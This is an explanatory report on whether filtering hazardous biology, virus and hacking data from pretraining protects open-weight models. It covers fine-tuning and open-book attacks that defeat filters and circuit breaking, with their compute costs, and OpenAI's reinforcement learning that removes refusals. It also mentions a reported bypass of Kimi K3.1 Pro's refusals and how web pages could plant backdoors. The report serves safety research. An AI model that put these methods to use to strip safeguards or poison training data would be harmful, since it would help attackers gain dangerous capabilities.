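Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the abstracts of 1,000 of the WMDP papers and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. In the closed-book test, the tested models saw only the question. In the open-book test, they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test.

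This is expected, because a filtered model still learns from the rest of its training data how to find the answer to a question in a passage. The small remaining gap may come from background knowledge that helped the unfiltered model understand the abstracts.

Circuit breaking helped here because it responds to the subject, wherever the information comes from. An abstract about a virus in the prompt produces the same kind of activations as knowledge about a virus learned in training, and the altered layers scramble both. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer many questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

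The team then fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, and no defence held. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and the abstracts supply the information the filter left out, so together they defeat both safeguards. This is the most serious result against stacking the two in an open-weight model.

How much this matters depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the right document. EleutherAI thinks it helps little, because that person could read the document themselves. That is reasonable for the test questions, which the team designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. But a real project would involve finding and combining many technical documents, and a capable assistant might help a great deal with that. The study couldn't test this because its models were too weak and its questions too easy.

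The same weakness could be useful in closed models. A company could filter its training data, keep the sensitive material in a separate database, and give the model access to that database only for trusted users. Outsiders cannot bypass this restriction as long as the company controls both the weights and the database.

### False facts and toxic text

The two models the team had trained on false biology did little better under attack than before it. Training on false information had looked promising because researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

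The false papers came in two versions. One changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert would notice nothing odd. The other was close to nonsense and full of high-school facts about cells. The team used each version on one Strong Filter model.

The false papers seemed to slow the models' learning slightly during the fine-tuning attack, but only on multiple-choice questions. They didn't help against the other attacks and sometimes made the models easier to break. The team found no convincing evidence that combining the false papers with filtering worked better than filtering alone.

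Correctly falsified papers could not have taught the models true biology, so the team looked for other explanations. It suspected that biology-flavoured text had helped the models do well on the exam without knowing the answers, and that Claude's method of rewriting was partly responsible. Claude had falsified each paper separately, so the papers did not present a consistent set of false facts. A model trained on thousands of conflicting errors may not learn any of them. A carefully planned set of false documents might work better, but the team did not try one.

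Filtering did poorly at preventing bad behaviour. The team attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, Maini and colleagues. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data with toxic and harmful text removed. This time an attack succeeded if the model complied with a harmful request. The filtered model was only slightly harder to break by fine-tuning than the ordinary one, and it was easier to break with examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking was effective on these models. The models are small, but the filtering result fits the team's suspicion that filtering is not suited to preventing general tendencies.

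### What an attack costs

The team's fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs, an average of 8.5 processor-hours each, and allow about 10 for a run that changes all the weights. At $5 per processor-hour, such a run costs about $50.

Applied to the attack's 305 million tokens, EleutherAI's formula for training costs gives a similar figure:

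C = 8.32 × P × D = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁹ operations.

During pretraining, the team's H100 processors each performed 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and an H200 has the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. At that rate, the attack would take about 8.7 hours. Even if the 17 hours were for a single run, the price would be only $170.

The defender needs far more computation than the attacker. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took about 15 times as many operations as one attack. Pretraining a single model took around 15,600 H100-hours, or more than $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

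A larger model would cost more to attack because the number of operations grows with the number of parameters. For a model 100 times the size, attacked with the same amount of text, the formula gives about $5,000. A larger model might need more text, as Maiwald and colleagues found with larger protein models, but computing costs of this order would not stop a well-funded group.

The team acknowledged that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and code to run thousands more, at very little extra cost. Lack of skill is an obstacle to the first 100 steps but hardly matters after that. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some would-be attackers cannot fine-tune a model at all, but this protects an unfiltered model with circuit breaking just as well as it protects a filtered one.

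That leaves data as the main obstacle. The $50 figure applies only if the attacker already has suitable documents. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and EleutherAI suggests that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. The $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost of the papers alone, because it also paid for the exam questions and for work on subjects other than biology. Finding published papers is cheaper than writing an exam about them, if the attacker knows which papers to look for.

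How resistant a model is therefore depends on the attacker. Fine-tuning on any available text removes circuit breaking but doesn't help someone attacking a filtered model. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model on the best documents the filter removed makes some progress, and one who uses texts an expert would choose makes more, for about the price of a textbook. Filtering is the biggest obstacle for people who know least about the subject, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

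The study could not show how hard it would be to assemble the data for a real weapon. Truly hazardous material may be much scarcer than the proxy papers and take more expertise to recognise. EleutherAI says nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to what a model learns from it.

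## AISI's test of data filtering in protein models

Filtered language models resisted fine-tuning best when the attacker had no good documents about the removed subject. Attackers rarely have that problem with AI models for biology, because most of the protein or gene sequences that developers remove are already in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues studied how well filtering works under these conditions, in a paper AISI published on 26 October 2026.

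Seven of the paper's twelve authors work at AISI. The others come from the University of Oxford, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Broad Institute, or work independently. None lists an affiliation with Meta, whose researchers designed ESM-2, the model the team rebuilt. AISI therefore used Meta's published methods without the kind of partnership it had with EleutherAI.

### Models that read proteins and DNA

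A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. During training, a program hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn which changes a protein can tolerate and which parts of the chain touch when it folds.

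Biologists use such models to study mutations and design drugs. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes the newest open ESM models from Biohub, the research non-profit that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started. The models designed proteins that bind to five disease targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that the proteins worked.

Genome language models do the same with DNA, which has only four letters. The best known is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, built with NVIDIA and several universities. They trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

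Developers usually release these models openly. They are much smaller than the leading chatbots, so a university laboratory can run and retrain them for its own work. Arc Institute's March 2026 post *Evo 2* reports over 100,000 downloads of the model from Hugging Face in about a year. Outside researchers have used the model to study Alzheimer's risk and farm animals, and one group compressed it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds.

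### The filters on Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2's developers worried that an open model might help someone design a dangerous virus, so they left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. Arc Institute reports that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses, and that the sequences it generated for pathogenic viral proteins were "effectively random".

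The company EvolutionaryScale used a similar filter on the training data for its protein model ESM3-open. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists virus-related data and some other proteins among the material removed. The developers found that filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins.

In 2025, two groups tested whether fine-tuning could undo the Evo 2 filter. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. Two members of the group, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, so the builders had some part in this test. Maiwald and Oliver Crook also worked on this test, before the AISI study.

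Black and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. Random guessing on DNA gives 4. On 12 viral genomes that the team had held back, fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

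The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 at predicting which mutations help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. Chance is 0.5, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 could process at once, which may have lowered its score. Still, the result is weak evidence that fine-tuning recovered a useful ability.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results in some tests. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on close relatives of a virus species, using an H100, Evo 2 predicted that species' DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Fine-tuning helped much less when the model had to predict across genera, the next level up in biological classification. In one of the two families tested, it produced no significant improvement.

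Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 contained relevant information before any fine-tuning. A simple statistical readout of its internal activity predicted the effects of viral mutations with a rank correlation of 0.159, where 0 means no relation to laboratory results and 1 means a perfect ranking. An unfiltered ESM-2 model had a similar score. But the same readout from Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences, scored about 0.10, so much of the signal may have little to do with what Evo 2 learned about viruses. The researchers call the correlations modest and say their findings do not show a real-world threat.

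Neither group could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, because its developers never trained one. Nobody could therefore tell how much capability the filter had removed or when fine-tuning had restored it. ESM-2 is a poor substitute because it has a different design and was trained on proteins rather than DNA.

### Training the missing comparison

Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters) and a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences. They applied four increasingly broad filters, each of which also removed everything the narrower ones did.

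| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Families of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Families of viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained 23 models, each on about 315 billion tokens, where a token is a single amino acid. To save money, it did not train 3-billion-parameter models with the two narrowest filters. The team used less than a third as many training steps as Meta used for ESM-2, but its unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as Meta's.

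The first of three tests was the training task itself, filling in hidden amino acids. In the second, the model ranked mutations by how well the altered protein should work, and the team compared its ranking with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. In the third, the team checked whether the model's internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

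### What the filter took away

Models trained without viral data performed worse on viral proteins in all three tests, and the drop was greater in larger models. For mutations, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no significant fall in smaller models. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models filled in hidden amino acids about as well as the unfiltered ones, and the largest was slightly better at predicting contacts.

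The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, their score on viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the models trained without viral data. On non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23. Evidently, a bigger filtered model could learn more about proteins in general without learning much more about viruses.

Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids, among virus families with enough test sequences to measure. This is partly because the team built a test in which retroviruses made up at least 18% of the viral sequences, though they were only about 3% of the viral sequences removed.

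The mutation results have the same problem. The average fall across all 31 experiments was 0.124, but the average for the six on retroviruses was 0.342. Without those six, the average would be about 0.07. For the family that includes influenza, the fall was 0.018 across nine experiments.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that their unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more capability to remove there. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models. The study therefore shows that filtering can prevent a model from becoming good at a family of viruses, but it provides less evidence about the families on which the unfiltered model was already poor. Filtering might remove more capability from a stronger model.

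At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the model's loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter raised it by 0.161 but removed 42 times as many sequences to do so. The broadest filter did little harm elsewhere, though, so a developer concerned only with these test results would have little reason to choose the narrowest one.

### The cost of relearning

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences it had removed, until they matched unfiltered models of the same size that had received no extra training. The table gives the compute this took in exaFLOPs, each a billion billion arithmetic operations, and its cost at $4 per H100-hour. The figures for hidden amino acids come from the broadest filter. They are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

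| Model size | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1–$1.50) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–$15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–$4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–$79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–$23) |

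The most expensive case took 12 to 20 H100-hours. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that a processor would manage 34% of its theoretical maximum of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the upper figure works out as

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours, or about $79.

These prices are low mainly because the models are small. Pretraining the largest one took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual rule of thumb, so recovery took about 0.25% to 0.42% of the original training compute. That is several times the share EleutherAI used to attack its filtered language models, so the protein filter was not especially weak by that measure. The dollar cost matters more to an attacker, though, and almost anyone could afford $79.

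Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing needed to undo the filter could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but their own figures give limited support for this. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as a 650-million-parameter one. If both needed the same number of tokens, the total would rise from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs to about 17–19, well inside the range the team measured. The larger model may therefore have needed no more data than the smaller one. If that pattern continued, undoing the filter on a 100-billion-parameter model would cost only two or three thousand dollars.

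Relearning viral proteins made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at other proteins, though it lost far less than it regained. Even after the full course of fine-tuning, scores on a few individual mutation experiments stayed below the unfiltered model's.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the language models. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth. Training on permitted data taught both models the task but did not replace most of what the filter had removed.

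AISI described filtering in the protein study as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". This is compatible with the tenfold advantage AISI reported for language models in August 2025, which was relative to weaker safeguards and did not measure the resources an attacker would need.

The team also published much less than EleutherAI had, withholding the models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code because it considered the main finding a possible information hazard.

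### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Two studies of language models also found that the effect of filtering grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, a model trained with only the words and phrases removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

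Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters, where the removed subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which any text can provide, and that larger models learn more about specific subjects, so removing a subject's data affects them more. The protein results fit this explanation.

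The studies disagree about whether larger models are also harder to retrain.

| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Grew with model size | Grew with model size | Same for every size |
| Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining | Performance after about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model |
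| Result for larger models | Needed a smaller share | Recovered less | Needed more computing and, by the team's account, a larger share of pretraining tokens |

Much of the disagreement could come from these differences in method. Rathi and Radford gave their largest model about 30 times as much training text as their smallest. If both had needed the same amount of fine-tuning text, the share would have fallen by a factor of about 30 even though the larger model was no easier to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so their shares could not fall for this reason.

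Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of fine-tuning, which makes less difference to a larger model because it has already had far more training. They describe this as a test of a limited adversary and expect more data to restore some of the missing ability. Their result is encouraging about resistance to casual tampering but does not show what full recovery would require. All three studies used models that are small by current standards, and Roland and colleagues ran each experiment only once on models with 2 billion or more parameters.

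### Removable modules and restricted data

Filtering also requires a developer to train separate models if it wants to give trusted users knowledge that it withholds from everyone else. The developer could instead teach one model everything but confine the sensitive knowledge to parameters that it can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which data updates which parameters. Its lead author, Alex Cloud, also worked with Roland and colleagues on GRAM, their version of the method.

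GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model, beside a large core that handles everything. The output of each layer's core and modules is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training program reaches a virology text, it turns on the virology module and always updates it. It updates the core on only some of these texts (half of them, in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. Before an open release, the developer would set that m to 0 and delete the module.

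In a test of models with 800 million parameters, one GRAM model did about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked better when labels were missing. When the team labelled only half the data, the filtered models learned the unwanted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module begins to specialise, it absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled texts. This could help with the documents a filter inevitably misses.

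GRAM does not solve the problem of public data, since anyone who downloads the model without its virology module can train it on virology again. Without the module, the model resisted the small amount of fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model did. The team has not tested GRAM on instruction-tuned models, and adding it to a commercial training system would take considerable work.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the biological models themselves, or to the data someone would need to retrain them. Their results offer some support for data controls. When they removed only certain viral families, the 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at those families, and its training on other families did not easily make up for the missing data. The Evo 2 tests by Wei and colleagues suggest that data controls would also have to cover close relatives. Such controls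 would do little about sequences that are already public.

Controlling access to the models may have its own weakness. On the day the protein study came out, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological tools from limited information. If agents can, withholding a model's weights will offer less protection once its developers have described how they built it.

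## Data filtering by AI companies

OpenAI was filtering dangerous material out of its training data before EleutherAI and AISI published their study. It built filters for GPT-4o, a closed-weight model from 2024, to catch text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and reused them in 2025 for its open-weight model GPT-OSS, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The method had therefore already been used in released models, but companies published little about how well it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it", and called them "incredibly secretive".

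### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes training pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without CBRN material. The filtered data came from a larger pool so that both models could train on the same number of examples.

The team first compared several ways of recognising harmful documents. It had no labelled examples, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some, then scored each classifier on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Sonnet, given written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the team ran the small model instead and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

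The two-step filter failed, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison. Models trained on the filter's output did slightly better on the dangerous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real training data. A developer who checks only a filter's accuracy on sample documents could therefore choose a bad filter. The reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

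The small classifier worked better on its own. It lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of what the model scored above the 25% chance level:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%.

By the same calculation, EleutherAI's Strong Filter removed about 46%, from a model that started at 52.79%. The comparison is rough because the models, and probably the questions, differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model had also learned little of the subject, so there was little for a filter to remove. General knowledge, prose and coding showed no significant drop, while the mathematics results were noisy.

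Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, and left that to future work. The omission matters less for a company that keeps its weights private. The team also did not say whether Anthropic had trained any released Claude model on filtered data, so the post is evidence that the company is interested in filtering, but not that it has used filtering in a product.

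### How OpenAI filtered and attacked GPT-OSS

OpenAI reused older filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content on the pretraining data for GPT-OSS, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the cuts by comparing GPT-OSS with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without them. They trained both models to stop refusing requests and gave them biology tests. GPT-OSS did about as well as its general ability would predict, so halving the biology data had no substantial effect.

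This result may not conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering takes away more from larger models, even though GPT-OSS is far larger than any model they trained. Halving a dataset is a weak form of filtering, because a model can learn the same fact from the half that remains, as happened when Roland and colleagues labelled only half their data. The comparison also shows little about the CBRN filters, because the halving is the only difference Wallace and colleagues mention between the two models' data.

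Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI attacked the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the attacker was skilled and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its general ability.

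For the biology attack, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it biology questions from public and private collections, including WMDP. They compared the resulting model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The attacked GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

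Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Browsing gets around a data filter in the same way the abstracts did in EleutherAI's open-book test.

In the hacking attack, the team trained GPT-OSS on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed at general tasks such as managing its time and using its tools, and more hacking practice did not fix these failures.

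OpenAI did not train GPT-OSS on the documents its CBRN filters had removed, though this attack would have tested the filters most directly. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it might have raised the scores further. EleutherAI ran this attack on its own filtered models, and their scores rose. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence about an attacker who removes refusals and adds a browser, but not about one who has collected the removed documents.

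The tests informed OpenAI's decision about releasing the models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either biology and chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little capability and together reach a dangerous level.

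### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the previous model, Kimi K3, post-trained with much more reinforcement learning. Three months earlier, the UK and US institutes had tested Kimi K3, which completed an attack on a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to NIST.

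*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Moonshot handled its model's hacking ability. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the mid-training data (text for a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

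Unlike EleutherAI and AISI, Moonshot did not filter data before pretraining. It built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, so the new model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking, and filtering could only limit what it learned afterwards.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, in both source and compiled form, and a short hint. It must exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. The targets, which include the Linux kernel, have their usual defences switched on. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. The percentages below are Moonshot's, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The last column converts them into whole tasks, assuming the test has 21.

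| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

### What the 9.5 points mean

Developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, and this one is informative even though the safeguard had little effect. The new training raised the score over Kimi K3 by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so by this measure the cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

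One explanation is that hacking skill comes with general programming skill, as O'Brien feared. Another is that Kimi K3 already had the security knowledge, and better coding and planning let K3.1 Pro use it. Moonshot's comparison is consistent with both. Telling them apart would require a model whose developer had removed the security material before pretraining.

The difference may also be partly due to chance. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. If that is the size, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts, and two runs of the same training could easily differ by that much. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could also produce the same percentages. Anyone with the full list of tasks and results could calculate the margin of error, but the test is private.

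It is also unclear how much the cuts weakened ordinary programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. K3.1 Pro is evidently strong at programming, but measuring the effect of the cuts would require a score for the version without them.

The biggest gap is fine-tuning, since Maier mentions no attempt to train the missing skills back into the model. OpenAI failed to improve GPT-OSS by training it on hacking puzzles, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning would fail here, because GPT-OSS was held back by weak general skills and K3.1 Pro appears not to have that problem. The model's size is some obstacle, because its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 processors, and an attacker would need to rent data-centre hardware. But the released model already solves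 81% of the tasks, so an attacker may see little reason to fine-tune it.

### Moonshot's release policy

In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It does not claim that K3.1 Pro is bad at hacking, but considers it within that limit because, by its account, the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open weights help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for flaws, and that hacking abilities should spread gradually.

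The policy gives outsiders a standard to hold Moonshot to, which most releases don't. But the limit rises whenever a closed-model company releases a model that is better at hacking. Moonshot could therefore publish a model of any strength as long as a stronger closed one came first, even though only the closed model's developer could still control how its model was used. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI used a fixed threshold as well as a comparison with other models, so its approach could in principle block a release even if a rival had already published an equally dangerous model.

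On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the cuts and just below it afterward. If the test has 21 tasks, though, each of those gaps is a single task.

### The release and the first outside test

Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, was online by the planned date of 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day.

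Five days after the planned date, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). They found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack, but that a simple bypass made it give harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. They tested its refusals, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts Moonshot's 81%, but it does mean that the refusals add little protection beyond whatever the data cuts achieved. By early December, no outside group appeared to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

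### Whether the companies credit the study

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic call the EleutherAI and AISI study "concurrent" with their own and do not claim to have built on it. They cite it again when they recommend research on fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's paper and said its results were similar. Similar results from two teams working separately support filtering more strongly than if one team had followed the other.

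OpenAI's paper on GPT-OSS cites the study once, in a list of works about attackers who fine-tune open models. It does not credit the study for the filters, which OpenAI had already built for GPT-4o.

For Moonshot, there is no sign of a connection. Neither Maier's account nor the news reports mention the study, though news reports seldom cover a company's research references. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful about hacking. According to AsiaOne, China had proposed a week before the announcement to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot itself cited its release policy.

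## Fully open models as test objects for safety research

Moonshot and OpenAI could report the effects of their data cuts because they held the training data, but outsiders could not check those reports. With a fully open model, anyone can run this kind of comparison. Safety researchers have mostly used EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo families, and more recently the Deep Ignorance models.

### What the data and checkpoints add

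With a fully open model, a researcher can test the effect of one kind of training text by going back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it, changing only that text, and training again. Any large difference between the two versions then comes from the change. Comparing two companies' models reveals little about this effect, because the models differ in size, data and many training decisions.

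EleutherAI built the Pythia models for experiments like this. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that reconstructs the exact training data for each step.

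Their own demonstration concerned gender stereotypes. They took four sizes of model back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated that last 7% with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all four models chose the stereotyped answer less often. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them.

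The fixed order matters because the order of the data may itself affect bias. Restarting training properly requires both the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to set how far it moves each weight. EleutherAI published both.

Ai2 went further with OLMo, whose first release included more than 500 checkpoints for its 7-billion-parameter model (*OLMo*, 2024). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) added the data and checkpoints for the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Few safety groups could repeat the whole process. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Most researchers therefore restart from a late checkpoint and redo only the stage they care about.

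Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Olmo's preference training, a stage in which the developer shows the model pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This stage made Olmo more capable in general but also more likely to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals (Ai2, 2026). Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It also found that Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that developers would be unlikely to test for.

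Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports separate work on OLMo 2 that tested the remedy. The company ranked the preference pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to harmful answers, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and retrained the model from Ai2's checkpoint. The retrained model gave fewer harmful answers on 120 new prompts. Ai2 supplied the materials for Goodfire's work on Olmo 3 and later interviewed the researchers for an article, but there is no sign that it helped design the experiments.

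### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can post, so an attacker could publish pages designed to give future models a backdoor. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, which would be hard to hide from a developer.

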